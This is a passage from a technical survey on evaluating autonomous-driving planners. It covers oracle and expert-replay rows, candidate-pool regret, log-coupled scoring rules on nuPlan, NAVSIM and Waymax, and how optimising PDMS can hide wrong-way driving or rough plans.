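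Perfect perception distinguishes a row on NAVSIM, where most planners use cameras or lidar, but not in nuPlan, where every planner receives near-perfect object tracks. Those tracks include only what the recorded car saw. Dauner and colleagues point out that if a planner drives faster than the human did, an object the recorded car had not yet seen can appear right in front of the ego. Expert replay stays close to the recorded positions, so it largely avoids this problem.

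### The best of many candidates

Many recent planners generate a pool of candidate trajectories and use a learned scorer to pick one. A candidate oracle replaces the scorer with the benchmark's true score and picks the highest-scoring candidate in every scene. Its result is therefore an upper bound, but only for planners that choose from the same pool.

DriveSTA, the planner in *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration*, generates 64 candidates per scene, refines them and picks one. Rao and colleagues compared two ways of training the refinement step. One used only the human trajectory as a target, while the other used several high-scoring alternatives and rules for matching each candidate to a nearby target.

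| Training targets | Selected PDMS | Best PDMS in the pool | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human trajectory | 93.24 | 96.94 | 3.70 |
| High-scoring alternatives | 94.75 | 99.77 | 5.03 |

The last column, often called regret, got worse even though the planner got better. The pool improved by 2.83 points, but the planner's choice improved by only 1.51. (The 5.03 comes from unrounded scores.)

Wu (2026), in *From Proxy Learning to Driving Decisions*, explains how to separate these effects. Let u* be the best score that any trajectory could get, u_pool the best score in the pool and u_sel the score of the selected candidate, all averaged over scenes. Then

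$$u^\star - u_{sel} = (u^\star - u_{pool}) + (u_{pool} - u_{sel}).$$

Wu calls the first bracket support regret, the loss from good plans missing from the pool. The second is selection regret, the loss from good plans in the pool that the scorer does not select. A better scorer can reduce only selection regret.

PDMS cannot exceed 100, so 100 is an upper bound on u*. With only the human trajectory as a target, DriveSTA then has a support regret of at most 3.06 points and a selection regret of 3.70. With the alternatives as well, its support regret is at most 0.23 points and its selection regret is 5.03. More candidates could therefore add almost nothing to the second version, while a better scorer could in principle add five points. A candidate oracle thus helps show whether to work on the candidates or on the scorer.

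Computing the 99.77 requires simulating every candidate against what the other road users did next, so it is not any planner's performance. A large gap also doesn't mean that a better scorer is achievable. Wu trained 216 variants of an adjustment to the scorer of a planner with 32 candidates per scene. None of the resulting configurations improved both halves of the validation set with both random seeds. That set had only 64 scenes, and Wu studied only one planner, so the finding may not generalize.

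A candidate oracle may also depend little on the planner named in the row. ZTRS, GTRS and Hydra-MDP all choose from the same fixed list of 16,384 trajectories. In *DriveTTO*, Rao, Tang and colleagues (2026) calculated an oracle PDMS of 99.88 for each of them, while the planners actually scored 87.13, 90.93 and 90.83. The oracle measures the list, so the planners' camera input doesn't affect it.

Larger candidate pools can make a planner worse. DriveTTO searches for better trajectories while the car is driving, without retraining the planner. To study the scorer separately, Rao and colleagues took the top 64 candidates from each of six planners and added 960 more. The best available PDMS rose by 0.22 to 1.47 points, but the PDMS of the candidate that a single learned scorer selected fell by 1.49 to 1.89 points.

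A made-up example shows why this can happen. Suppose half of all candidates hit the pedestrian at the crosswalk, and the scorer has a one in 1,000 chance of rating each of these above every safe candidate. With 32 colliding candidates in a pool of 64, the scorer picks a colliding candidate 3% of the time. With 512 in a pool of 1,024, it does so 40% of the time. Real errors are less independent, since a scorer that misrates one trajectory will often misrate nearby ones, so the risk would grow more slowly.

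Scores in the DriveTTO experiment also fell partly because the search had adapted 576 of the 960 new candidates to raise the predictions of the same scorer that then made the choice. The search therefore found plans that the scorer mistakenly rated too highly, which is Goodhart's law at the level of a single plan. Requiring a second scorer to agree recovered between 1.45 and 2.34 points, but one of the six planners still scored lower with the larger pool than with its original 64 candidates.

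An oracle's score can also depend on how researchers build the pool of plans and choose the scenes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) tests whether a model can choose between plans from two planners. It uses 200 NAVSIM scenes in which one plan scores above 0.9 and the other below 0.2, and each planner supplies the good plan in half of them. The oracle must therefore score above 0.9, while always following the same planner must give between 0.45 and 0.6. These scenes are well suited to comparing selectors, but the gap of at least 0.3 between the oracle and a single planner arises from how the scenes were selected and would be much smaller on ordinary scenes.

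In *Improving While Deployed*, Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2026) report an average displacement error of 0.327 m over six seconds for a candidate oracle, compared with 1.564 m for their best scorer. Five of the 133 candidates are slightly altered copies of the recorded human trajectory, which is also the reference for measuring the error. Restricting the oracle to the other 128 would show how close the driving model's own plans came to that trajectory.

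Motion forecasts are often scored by the displacement error of the best of several predicted trajectories, because the aim is to cover the possible futures. This measure is less suitable for planning because a car can drive only one trajectory, and *Unlocking Efficient Vehicle Dynamics Modeling via Analytic World Models* (2025) calls it unrealistic for that reason. The paper's planner simulates several trajectories and uses them to choose a single action.

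### The share of the gap closed

Papers often use an oracle row to express progress as a share:

$$\text{share of the gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}.$$

In an invented example, the baseline scores 70 and a new method scores 76. The method closes 60% of the gap between the baseline and the ceiling if the ceiling is 80, but only 24% if it is 95. If 95 is the score of an oracle that sees the future, and no real planner could score above 80, then 24% badly understates what the method achieved. The penalty for foresight described in the previous section is one way to bring the oracle's score closer to what a real planner can reach.

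A ceiling can also be too low. On Val14 with replayed traffic, PDM-Closed scores 17 points above the IDM baseline and expert replay, the ceiling, scores 18 above it, so PDM-Closed closes 94% of the gap. With reactive traffic, PDM-Closed scores 15 points above IDM but expert replay scores only 3 above it, so the share is 500%. A reader can tell from the 500% that the ceiling is wrong. If expert replay had scored 93 instead of 80 in reactive traffic, the share would have been a believable 94%, and the reader could have missed that the ceiling was too low.

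The share of the gap that a predictor closes can also mislead when the gap is small. True futures add 0.96 points to PDM-Closed's score with replayed traffic, so a new predictor that added half a point would close 52% of the gap, even though the gain might be noise. For DTPP, the gap is negative, so the share has no meaning.

A candidate oracle's score can change when the method changes. DriveSTA's gain of 1.51 points from the better targets is 41% of the gap to the old pool's oracle and 23% of the gap to the new pool's oracle. Both percentages are correct, but a reader who sees only one cannot tell which oracle it refers to. The gain in points should come first, and any percentage should be given with the oracle it refers to.

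### Rules for tables

Most misreadings of oracle rows are easy to prevent when writing the table.

1. Mark every row that uses the logged future or the true score, and explain the mark below the table. Ren and colleagues mark their oracle with a dagger and state that it picks the candidate with the lowest average error over six seconds.
2. Put these rows in a separate block and leave them out of rankings, bold type and claims about the best result. *Plan-R1* lists expert replay under its own type, "Expert".
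3. State the privileged inputs exactly: whose future the planner receives, how far ahead it reaches, and whether it comes from the recording or from a simulation. For a candidate oracle, give the size and origin of the pool and say how the scenes were chosen.
4. Leave a cell empty if the oracle has no clear meaning in that test, as Distelzweig and colleagues did for PDM-Closed in reactive traffic.
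5. Use the term "upper bound" only for a row that fully optimises the grading score, and say which planners it bounds. "Reference" is a safer label for the rest.

The table below shows one way to apply these rules to Val14. It includes *CaRL* (2025), which was trained by reinforcement learning and was the first purely learned planner to beat PDM-Closed with both kinds of traffic.

| Planner | Logged future used | Replayed traffic | Reactive traffic |
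|---|---|---|---|
| *CaRL* | None | 93.87 | 93.12 |
| PDM-Closed | None | 92.84 | 92.28 |
| **Reference rows, not ranked** | | | |
| PDM-Closed with true futures † | Movements of the ten nearest road users | 93.80 | – |
| Expert replay † | The ego's whole trajectory | 93.53 | 80.32 |

† Uses information that a car on the road would not have.

*CaRL*, a planner trained to drive well in this simulator, scores higher than both reference rows. This is unsurprising because neither row represents the best possible trajectory for the score. If the table called them upper bounds, the result would look like a mistake.

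## Separating driving quality from resemblance to the recording

Even if a planner has no privileged information, its score depends on the logged future when the scoring compares the ego with the recorded driver. Expert replay lost points in nuPlan's closed-loop test because the human sometimes broke the rules, but it could never lose points on a metric that measures distance from the recording.

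Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, propose scoring these two kinds of rule separately. The team, mostly from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics, built a planner called W-SQP and tested it against 25 driving rules.

### Log-coupled and log-independent rules

The score for each rule is the percentage of time steps without a violation:

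$$c_r = 100\left(1 - \frac{\text{steps that violate rule } r}{\text{all steps}}\right).$$

A rule is log-coupled if changing only the recording could change the score for the same drive. It is log-independent if the score depends only on the map, the traffic signals and what the ego and other road users did in the simulation. Rules about collisions, red lights and speed limits are log-independent.

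Two of the 25 rules are log-coupled. Path tracking counts a violation whenever the ego's position p_k is too far from the recorded position p_k* at the same moment:

$$\lVert p_k - p_k^\star \rVert > 2.4\ \text{m}.$$

Route adherence works the same way with a limit of 4.0 m, and also counts a violation if the headings differ by more than 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees).

Both rules penalise differences in timing as well as in path. At 10 m/s, a car that follows the recorded path a quarter of a second late is 2.5 m behind and violates path tracking. In the first crosswalk example, the human braked from 8 m/s at 2 m/s² and stopped after 16 m. A planner that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after 10.7 m, which is 5.3 m behind the human, and violates both rules for as long as the two cars wait for the pedestrian.

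A route rule does not have to use the recording in this way. The measure in *Closing the Navigation Compliance Gap in End-to-end Autonomous Driving* (2025) checks only whether a plan ends on any lane of the route, so plans that end in parallel lanes of the route get the same score.

### The imitation premium

Expert replay scores 100 on both log-coupled rules, and the proof takes two lines:

1. In expert replay, the ego's position and heading equal the recorded ones at every step, so the deviation is zero and never exceeds a limit.
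2. With no violations, c_r = 100, which is the maximum.

The proof doesn't depend on how the human drove, so a recorded driver who ran a red light would still score 100 for path tracking.

Now suppose a benchmark combines all the rules into a weighted average, C, with weights w_r. The gap between expert replay and a planner is the weighted sum of the gaps on each rule. Splitting this sum into the two kinds of rule, and replacing expert replay's log-coupled scores with 100, gives

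$$C^{expert} - C^{planner} = \underbrace{\sum_{\text{log-coupled}} w_r\,(100 - c_r^{planner})}_{\text{imitation premium}} + \underbrace{\sum_{\text{log-independent}} w_r\,(c_r^{expert} - c_r^{planner})}_{\text{difference in driving quality}}.$$

The imitation premium is never negative, so it can only count against the planner. The other sum can have either sign.

Hajieghrary and colleagues illustrate the premium with an empty, straight, two-lane road. The recorded driver stays in the centre of one lane. One planner copies this drive, and another makes the same movements in the centre of the other lane. Both obey every traffic rule and are equally fast and comfortable. If the lanes are 3.5 m wide, the planner in the other lane violates path tracking at every step but stays within the 4.0 m limit for route adherence. With 25 equally weighted rules and no other violations, it scores 96 and the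 copy scores 100. A planner that lost these four points but drove three points better than the human on the other rules would still rank below the human.

The example is idealised, since in a real test both planners would start from the same position and one would have to change lanes. But it shows that an average that includes a log-coupled rule can give different scores to two equally good drives.

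### Results on 150 Waymo scenes

W-SQP replans every 0.1 seconds over a three-second horizon. It minimises an objective that weights safety violations at 10⁸, traffic-rule violations at 10⁵, comfort violations at 10² and efficiency violations at 1.

Hajieghrary and colleagues ran it in Waymax on 150 complex scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, each about 19 seconds long. The other cars reacted using IDM. They also tested a simple path follower that sets its speed with IDM, and their own version of PDM-Closed. The table shows each planner's mean difference from expert replay in percentage points.

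| Rules | W-SQP | Path follower | PDM-Closed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 log-coupled | −10.1 | −67.0 | −32.1 |
| 16 log-independent, safety and traffic | −0.04 | −1.9 | −2.2 |
| 7 log-independent, mostly comfort | −0.75 | +2.5 | −1.9 |

With equal weights, W-SQP averages 1.04 points below expert replay over all 25 rules. The imitation premium accounts for 0.81 of this, because W-SQP scores 10.1 points lower on each of the two log-coupled rules (2 × 10.1 / 25). The other 0.23 is a real difference in driving, nearly all of it from harsher braking and more abrupt changes in acceleration. The 95% confidence interval for the difference from expert replay is −14.0 to −6.6 points on the log-coupled rules and −1.07 to +0.52 on the sixteen safety and traffic rules.

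Removing the two log-coupled rules changes whether W-SQP or expert replay wins more scenes. If differences of less than half a point count as ties, W-SQP wins 32 scenes and loses 44 on the full average, but wins 34 and loses 30 on the sixteen safety and traffic rules.

The mean of −0.04 hides larger differences in both directions.

| Rule | Expert replay | W-SQP | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not crossing the road edge | 99.98 | 97.12 | −2.9 |
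| Speed limit | 99.50 | 97.25 | −2.3 |
| Staying on the drivable surface | 100.00 | 97.94 | −2.1 |
| Distance to the car ahead | 85.93 | 88.53 | +2.6 |
| Clearance to the side | 54.99 | 56.85 | +1.9 |

The three losses are statistically significant, but the only significant gain among the sixteen rules is in distance to the car ahead. That gain may not reflect better driving, because expert replay cannot slow down when a simulated car ahead does. Without the two gains in the table, the mean over the other fourteen rules is −0.36. A planner that leaves the road more often may not be as safe as one that follows other cars more closely, even if the percentages cancel out.

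Scores on the three rules fell by an average of 4.8 points in the half of the scenes where W-SQP deviated most from the recording, and did not fall at all in the other half. Some of the imitation premium in this experiment therefore comes from scenes in which the car left the road, so it is not purely a penalty for harmless differences.

The result also depends on the scenes. On 50 randomly chosen scenes, W-SQP's difference was −16.7 points on the log-coupled rules and −1.0 on the sixteen others. Hajieghrary and colleagues interpret this as a stronger version of the same effect because the gap between the two figures is larger. But the loss in driving quality is also larger, at −1.0 compared with −0.04, although the median is still zero.

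### The recording inside the planner

W-SQP also uses the recording. Its cost function penalises the distance between the planned and recorded states at each of the next 30 steps, with ten times the weight on the last. The last recorded state is the human driver's state three seconds later, so W-SQP has a true-endpoint goal, as DiffStack does.

Hajieghrary and colleagues describe this reference as low-weight and say that a 2 m deviation is penalised about as much as a comfort violation. This is true only up to 2 m. Beyond that, a separate route constraint treats each additional metre as a traffic-rule violation, with a weight of 10⁵. For a plan 3 m from the recorded position, the route constraint adds a penalty of 100,000 at each step, whereas the reference adds at most 45, or 450 at the last step. The penalties therefore strongly favour W-SQP plans that stay within 2 m of the human, which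 also keeps them inside the 2.4 m limit for path tracking.

Hajieghrary and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces W-SQP's loss on the log-coupled rules. The recording may also improve the log-independent scores by making up for bad forecasts, as DiffStack's recorded goal did at the crosswalk. In a test on 30 scenes, giving W-SQP velocity forecasts taken from the logged future did not improve its results on the sixteen rules. Forecasts may matter little in these scenes, or the recorded trajectory may already have supplied the information.

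The route constraint could also have made W-SQP worse. All traffic rules share one penalty at each step, which depends only on the largest violation. If the ego is 3 m from the recorded position, it can exceed the speed limit by up to 1 m/s without increasing this penalty, but the test counts any excess above 0.8 m/s as a violation. This may explain some of the speeding in scenes with large deviations.

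The other two planners also use the recording, though they don't track the recorded positions over time. The PDM-Closed version uses the recorded path as its route, which takes it off the road in 26% of scenes. The path follower takes its preferred speed from the human's speeds in the same scene.

The scoring rules are not independent of W-SQP either, because they come from the same framework as its constraints. Twelve of the 25 rules have no counterpart in W-SQP, but it directly minimises approximations of most of the other 13. The human drivers were not trying to satisfy these particular definitions, and they break the side-clearance rule 45% of the time.

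The proof and the formula for the imitation premium don't depend on any of this. The experiment also supports the claim that log-coupled rules can dominate a comparison, since all three planners lost far more on them than on the safety and traffic rules. W-SQP remained 8 to 26 points behind expert replay when the path-tracking limit was set anywhere from 1 to 6 m. The experiment does not show that W-SQP would match the human's safety without the human's trajectory.

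A rerun could settle this if W-SQP drove the same 150 scenes with retuned weights and took its route and target speed from the map. The original and map-based versions would both be scored with these rules and with a set from another group, such as Waymax's own collision and off-road measures. If the map-based version's safety scores stayed close to expert replay's under both sets, the claim would hold for a planner that could run in a real car. If the scores fell only for the map-based version, the original had been relying on the human's trajectory. Getting the routes would take some work, because *EasyChauffeur* (2024) lists Waymax's map-based routes as unavailable and uses the logged trajectory instead.

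### Log-coupling in other benchmarks

nuPlan's closed-loop score does not penalise distance from the recorded position, but it measures the ego's progress relative to the human's, so the same drive would score differently against a faster human. This makes the score log-coupled by Hajieghrary and colleagues' own definition, although they list it as free of log-coupled rules. Waymax's progress measure is also log-coupled, since Gulino, Fu and colleagues divide by the distance the recorded car covered. They report displacement from the recording separately.

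The AlpaSim simulator uses the recording more directly. It gives a drive credit for how far it gets along the human's path, and stops scoring if the ego strays more than 4 m from that path. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) uses this default protocol for its closed-loop results. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), which shrinks a driving model by removing parts of it, measures how often the rule affects valid drives. The model receives no navigation command, so nothing tells it which way the human went at a junction. In one scene, the full model turned right into a clear side street where the human had gone straight. It scored 0.221 out of 1, while a smaller version that went straight scored 1.

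The full model took an alternative route in 6.3% of drives on 150 random scenes and 10.5% on 100 harder ones. A drive counted as an alternative route if, after scoring stopped, the car continued for at least 10 m without colliding or leaving the road. The 4 m rule lowered the average score across all drives by an estimated 0.037 on the random scenes and 0.063 on the harder ones. These estimates understate the rule's effect on valid detours because they add back only progress along the recorded path.

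*Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) explains that NAVSIM's second version ignores a planner's violation if the recorded human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising planners for labelling errors, or for sensible manoeuvres such as briefly entering the opposite lane to pass an obstacle. But it also means that expert replay passes every pass-or-fail rule by construction, and that other planners are excused even if they broke the rule for no good reason.

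These exemptions are common. In *When an Evaluation Rule Writes Training Labels*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that the human failed at least one rule in 12,576 of 103,288 NAVSIM training scenes, and that 9,982 of these involved lane keeping. In the median lane-keeping case, 14,391 of 16,384 candidate trajectories also failed, and the exemption changed all of these failures to passes in the training labels the team examined. *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation* (2026) describes a more extreme case, in which a numerical fault could send both the planner's car and the human reference kilometres off the road in simulation. The exemption then changed the planner's failures to passes.

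### Why human driving is still useful evidence

Cao and colleagues had a good reason to consult the recording. A human driver responds to things that no rule covers, so a large deviation from the recording can mean that the planner missed something. W-SQP's road departures fit this pattern.

Rule-based scores can also misjudge driving in rare situations. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025), whose Waymo dataset *WOD-E2E* covers 4,021 such situations, give the example of a flock of birds on the road, which is hard to label as an object a car could hit. A fixed rule would also penalise braking harshly or driving partly off the road, though either may be the best response in an emergency. *DriveJudge* (2026) addresses this by switching off rules that would penalise drives human annotators judged reasonable. The resulting score agreed with the annotators on 93.8% of drives, though this is partly circular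 because their judgements determined which rules to switch off.

Closeness to a single recording is a weak measure of good driving. Across 83 planners, Cao and colleagues found almost no correlation between displacement error and nuPlan's closed-loop score. In *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026), one planner's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in drives it completed (2.0 m). Those drives may have differed in difficulty, but on the same drives, adjusting the plans by a few centimetres raised two planners' closed-loop scores by 16.5 and 9.5 points, even though one planner's plans moved slightly further from the human path.

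Xu and colleagues compare each plan with three different trajectories per scene, which human raters have scored from 0 to 10, instead of with a single drive. A plan gets a trajectory's rating if it stays close enough to that trajectory, which at 11 m/s or more means within 4 m lengthwise and 1 m sideways at the three-second mark. Outside this margin, the score falls quickly, to a minimum of 4. A plan 20% outside the margin of a trajectory rated 10 would get 6.3. In the two-lane example, both drives could score 10 if the raters had given a 10 to a trajectory in each lane. But a good plan that resembles none of the three trajectories would still lose points, so this method only reduces the imitation premium.

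Evaluations can also report human resemblance separately from the quality score, as Hajieghrary and colleagues recommend. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) reports displacement from the recording as a measure of similar behaviour, separately from collisions and road departures. The quality score must then include its own measure of progress, or a planner could score well by standing still. Hajieghrary and colleagues suggest the share of the map route that the ego completes. On this measure, expert replay scored 0.93, W-SQP 0.91 and the path follower 0.89, while a car that did nothing would score close to zero.

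## Testing a hand-written score after planners optimise it

A score that doesn't measure how closely a plan matches the recording can still mislead once planners optimise it. Researchers designed PDMS, the NAVSIM benchmark's score, to grade planners, and many now also train planners on it.

### The PDMS formula

*NAVSIM* defines the score of one plan in one scene as

$$\text{PDMS} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,C}{12}.$$

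The first two factors are gates. NC (no at-fault collision) is 0 if the ego causes a collision with another road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise. DAC (drivable-area compliance) is 0 if the ego leaves the road and 1 otherwise.

The other three terms form a weighted average. EP (ego progress) is the ego's progress along the route divided by PDM-Closed's progress in the same scene, capped at 1. TTC (time to collision) is 1 if the time to collision never falls below a set minimum. C (comfort) is 1 if acceleration, turning and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within fixed limits.

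In the first crosswalk example, a planner that brakes at 3 m/s² stops after 10.7 m. Suppose PDM-Closed would stop after 18 m. Progress is then 10.7/18 = 0.59, and if the plan passes every other check, its score is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5(0.59) + 5(1) + 2(1)}{12} = 0.83.$$

The human driver, who stopped after 16 m, would score 0.95, and a plan that hits the pedestrian would score 0. A car that stands still when it could safely drive on gets nothing for progress but still scores 7/12, or 0.58.

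The formula works only for single scenes. Applying it to TransFuser's average components gives 80.1 instead of the true average of 84.0. This is partly because a scene that fails a gate also counts as zero progress, so the failure lowers the result twice.

Calculating PDMS requires the logged future, so a car on the road could only predict its score. The collision and time-to-collision terms depend on where other road users went in the four seconds after the decision, and NAVSIM's first version replays those movements. The progress term depends on a run of PDM-Closed, which, as *Driving on Registers* (2026) notes, has access to complete ground truth.

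### From grading planners to training them

Planners first used the score to select trajectories. The winner of the 2024 NAVSIM challenge, which drew 143 teams, trained a network to predict the components of PDMS for many candidate trajectories, then chose one by combining those predictions with a score for how closely each candidate resembled human driving.

Later planners follow the benchmark's formula more closely. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains nine separate networks to predict the nine components of EPDMS, the successor to PDMS. Its planner combines the predictions using the benchmark's own formula and drives the candidate trajectory with the highest result. A better scorer could raise a planner's PDMS considerably. In an oracle study in *DriveSuprim* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2025), the candidate that a scorer rated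 highest averaged a PDMS of 91.9, while the best of its top 256 candidates averaged 98.7.

PDMS also became a reward for reinforcement learning, in which a planner tries plans and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. *FlowR2A* uses PDMS both to construct rewards and to evaluate the result. *DriveReward* (2026) compares PDMS alone with a reward that adds predicted scores for obeying traffic laws and following commands.

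None of this gives the planner privileged information at test time, since the logged future is used only as a training label. But the planner is now trained on the same score that grades it, so any fault in the score is also a fault in its training objective. For example, NAVSIM does not penalise the ego for being hit from behind, so a planner loses no points for the collision if it brakes and the replayed car behind hits it. *ReCogDrive* (2025), which introduces a planner trained with PDMS rewards, lists the lack of interaction in NAVSIM's simulator as a limitation.

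Not every planner optimises the benchmark score. The planner in *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) simulates candidate paths with the benchmark's controller, but it does not use any of the benchmark's checks to accept or reject a plan.

### Three ways to lose information

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether gains in PDMS still mean better driving after planners optimise for it. The paper divides scoring into four steps: a controller executes the plan, the benchmark measures the resulting motion, each measurement is converted into a component score, and a formula combines the component scores.

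Suppose D is a measured behaviour, such as distance driven against traffic, and c(D) is its component score. If everything else stays fixed, the chain rule gives the effect of D on the total score S:

$$\frac{dS}{dD} = \frac{\partial S}{\partial c} \times \frac{dc}{dD}.$$

The first factor is zero if the formula omits the component, and the second is zero wherever a threshold gives different values of D the same component score. Even if neither is zero, the controller may smooth out a difference between two plans before the benchmark takes its measurements.

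NAVSIM calculates driving-direction compliance, which falls when the ego drives against traffic, but gives it zero weight in PDMS. To test the effect of this omission, Zhu and colleagues took plans that follow the route and shifted them sideways by 1.75 or 3.5 m without changing their speed. They kept 42 pairs, from 37 scenes, in which both plans passed the two gates, had the same time-to-collision and comfort scores, and made almost equal progress.

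Zhu and colleagues checked the shifted plans against the lane directions on the map and found that they drove an average of 8.80 m against traffic. The mean difference in PDMS was 0.000019. If direction had been a third gate, the wrong-way plans would have scored 0.797 lower on average.

The tiny difference shows that real test scenes contain wrong-way plans that pass every other check, and training a planner on PDMS does not discourage such plans. The difference follows from the formula and from how the team matched the pairs, so it does not measure how often planners drive the wrong way.

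Zhu and colleagues then used NAVSIM's standard test set to compare released planners before and after optimisation. ReCogDrive comes in two sizes, 2B and 8B, both trained first by imitating humans and then by reinforcement learning. NoRD is trained in the same two stages and chooses from a fixed set of trajectories taken from human drives. TOAD leaves the weights of a trained planner, DrivoR, unchanged and searches for a better plan while driving. It samples 64 plans, keeps the eight with the highest predicted scores, samples new plans around them, and repeats this for ten rounds.

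| Planner | PDMS | Direction compliance | Lane keeping | Heading jitter (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.863 → 0.905 | 0.980 → 0.967 | 0.860 → 0.802 | 0.50 → 1.69 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.869 → 0.903 | 0.980 → 0.974 | 0.857 → 0.832 | 0.64 → 1.56 |
| NoRD | 0.738 → 0.846 | 0.946 → 0.963 | 0.813 → 0.827 | 0.99 → 0.78 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 0.948 → 0.949 | 0.969 → 0.965 | 0.849 → 0.840 | 0.39 → 0.25 |

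Heading jitter measures how unevenly a plan turns from one half-second step to the next. PDMS includes none of the last three columns.

Reinforcement learning raised ReCogDrive-2B's PDMS by 4.2 points on the 100-point scale, but its direction compliance fell by 1.3 points. That drop is equivalent to about 160 more scenes out of roughly 12,000 scoring zero for direction. A more lenient measure that ignores junctions, where the right direction can be ambiguous, fell by a similar amount.

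NoRD improved in every column, so optimising an incomplete score doesn't always worsen the aspects of driving it doesn't measure. However, NoRD started from a much lower score and had more room to improve.

TOAD's results depend on the details of its search. On a harder set of scenes, the true PDMS of the candidate with the highest predicted score rose by 0.008 after one round, but its direction compliance fell from 0.94 to 0.91. When choosing which plan to drive, TOAD also penalises uncomfortable plans and plans far from the original proposals. After ten rounds, the plans it drove had a direction compliance of 0.931, compared with 0.906 for the candidates with the highest predicted scores. Adding direction to TOAD's objective raised compliance slightly.

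Plans failed the comfort check in only 410 of 291,504 evaluations (0.14%). For the planners that Zhu and colleagues examined more closely, the largest value in a scene averaged about a third of its limit. Because nearly every plan passes, the comfort term cannot distinguish a smooth plan from a moderately rough one.

The other components are also coarse. DiffusionDriveV2, a planner trained by reinforcement learning, generates 800 candidates per scene. In 274 of 450 scenes, several candidates tied for the highest PDMS, with an average of 147 in each tie. Heading jitter averaged 0.43 in some tied plans and 7.29 in others, but PDMS could not be used to pick the smoother ones.

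A threshold can also hide a change caused by training. On nuPlan with replayed traffic, reinforcement learning raised the closed-loop score of the Plan-R1 planner from 0.855 to 0.889. The average peak in forward jerk rose by 18%, from 0.77 to 0.90 m/s³, with no clear change in the comfort score. That is still gentle compared with NAVSIM's limit of 4.13 m/s³, so the result is better evidence that the comfort score misses some changes than that the planner drives badly.

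NAVSIM measures the simulated car's motion, which the controller makes smoother than the plan. After reinforcement learning, the average peak acceleration in ReCogDrive-2B's plans rose from 1.14 to 2.84 m/s², but the simulated car's average peak rose only from 0.88 to 1.20 m/s².

Zhu and colleagues also smoothed DiffusionDriveV2's plans by averaging each position with its two neighbours. This removed 70 to 74% of the heading jitter but changed the average PDMS by less than 0.01. In one scene, a visibly wavy plan from this planner scored 0.979, while the human's recorded trajectory scored 0.878.

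Real cars have controllers too, and turning rough plans into smooth driving is part of a controller's job, as Zhu and colleagues also point out. But PDMS measures the planner together with this particular controller, and the planner may do worse with another one.

A component score can rise even when the behaviour it is meant to measure does not improve. NoRD's average progress score rose by 0.091, although its plans became slower and 0.66 m shorter, because the formula counted part of its improvement in safety as progress. The share of scenes in which NoRD passed both gates rose from 81.7% to 92.3%, while progress in those scenes hardly changed (0.846 to 0.847).

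### The same training under two execution methods

To see whether the gains depend on the controller, Zhu and colleagues ran planners in WorldEngine, a simulator that renders new camera images as the ego vehicle moves. They used 288 scenes, chosen because another planner had failed in them. Traffic was replayed, each run lasted four seconds, and the planner replanned every half second.

In one condition, NAVSIM's controller and vehicle model executed each plan. In the other, called playback, the simulator moved the ego vehicle exactly to the position the plan gave for half a second ahead. The planners, scenes and scoring were the same in both. The table also includes Qwen-Drive, whose reward combines terms like those in PDMS with closeness to the human trajectory.

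| Planner | PDMS with controller | Change | PDMS with playback | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive-2B | 0.580 → 0.798 | +0.218 | 0.688 → 0.452 | −0.236 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 0.628 → 0.786 | +0.158 | 0.690 → 0.490 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | 0.697 → 0.834 | +0.136 | 0.787 → 0.398 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | 0.462 → 0.648 | +0.186 | 0.516 → 0.672 | +0.156 |
| DrivoR with TOAD | 0.843 → 0.916 | +0.073 | 0.761 → 0.854 | +0.093 |

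The same reinforcement learning made ReCogDrive-2B much better with the controller and much worse with playback. Qwen-Drive and the larger ReCogDrive also improved with the controller and got worse with playback. For all three, the 95% confidence intervals for both the gain and the loss exclude zero. NoRD and TOAD kept their gains under both methods.

The reversal seems to require replanning. When Zhu and colleagues froze Qwen-Drive's first plan for the full four seconds, switching from the controller to playback changed the reinforcement-learned model's score by only −0.005. With replanning, the ego vehicle's new position and speed become inputs to the next plan, so an error can grow.

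Qwen-Drive's speed grew in this way in an earlier set of playback runs. After reinforcement learning, 83% of its plans had the car slowing down between half a second and one second ahead. But each new plan had a higher speed for the same moment than the plan before it, by an average of 2.2 m/s. In one scene, the car accelerated from 4.9 to 17.1 m/s in four seconds and left the road.

A possible explanation is that playback passes on roughness that the controller would remove. Playback calculates the ego's new speed from two planned positions 0.1 seconds apart, so if one of Qwen-Drive's positions were 10 cm too far forward, the speed would be wrong by 1 m/s. Training on PDMS does little to discourage such errors because the controller smooths them out before scoring. Zhu and colleagues consider a similar explanation but do not isolate the cause. NoRD's human trajectories and TOAD's penalties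 may have protected them from such errors, but that is also untested.

The losses show that ReCogDrive's gain in PDMS depends on how the simulator executes plans, but they don't show that it would drive badly on the road. Playback is less realistic than a controller, since no car can follow every plan exactly, and a real car's controller would differ from both methods. The scenes were also short and unusually difficult.

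### What EPDMS repairs

NAVSIM's second version replaces PDMS with the Extended Predictive Driver Model Score (EPDMS). Cao and colleagues define it with four gates and five weighted terms. Leaving aside its exemptions for rules that the human driver also broke, the formula is

$$\text{EPDMS} = NC \cdot DAC \cdot DDC \cdot TLC \cdot \frac{5\,EP + 5\,TTC + 2\,LK + 2\,HC + 2\,EC}{16}.$$

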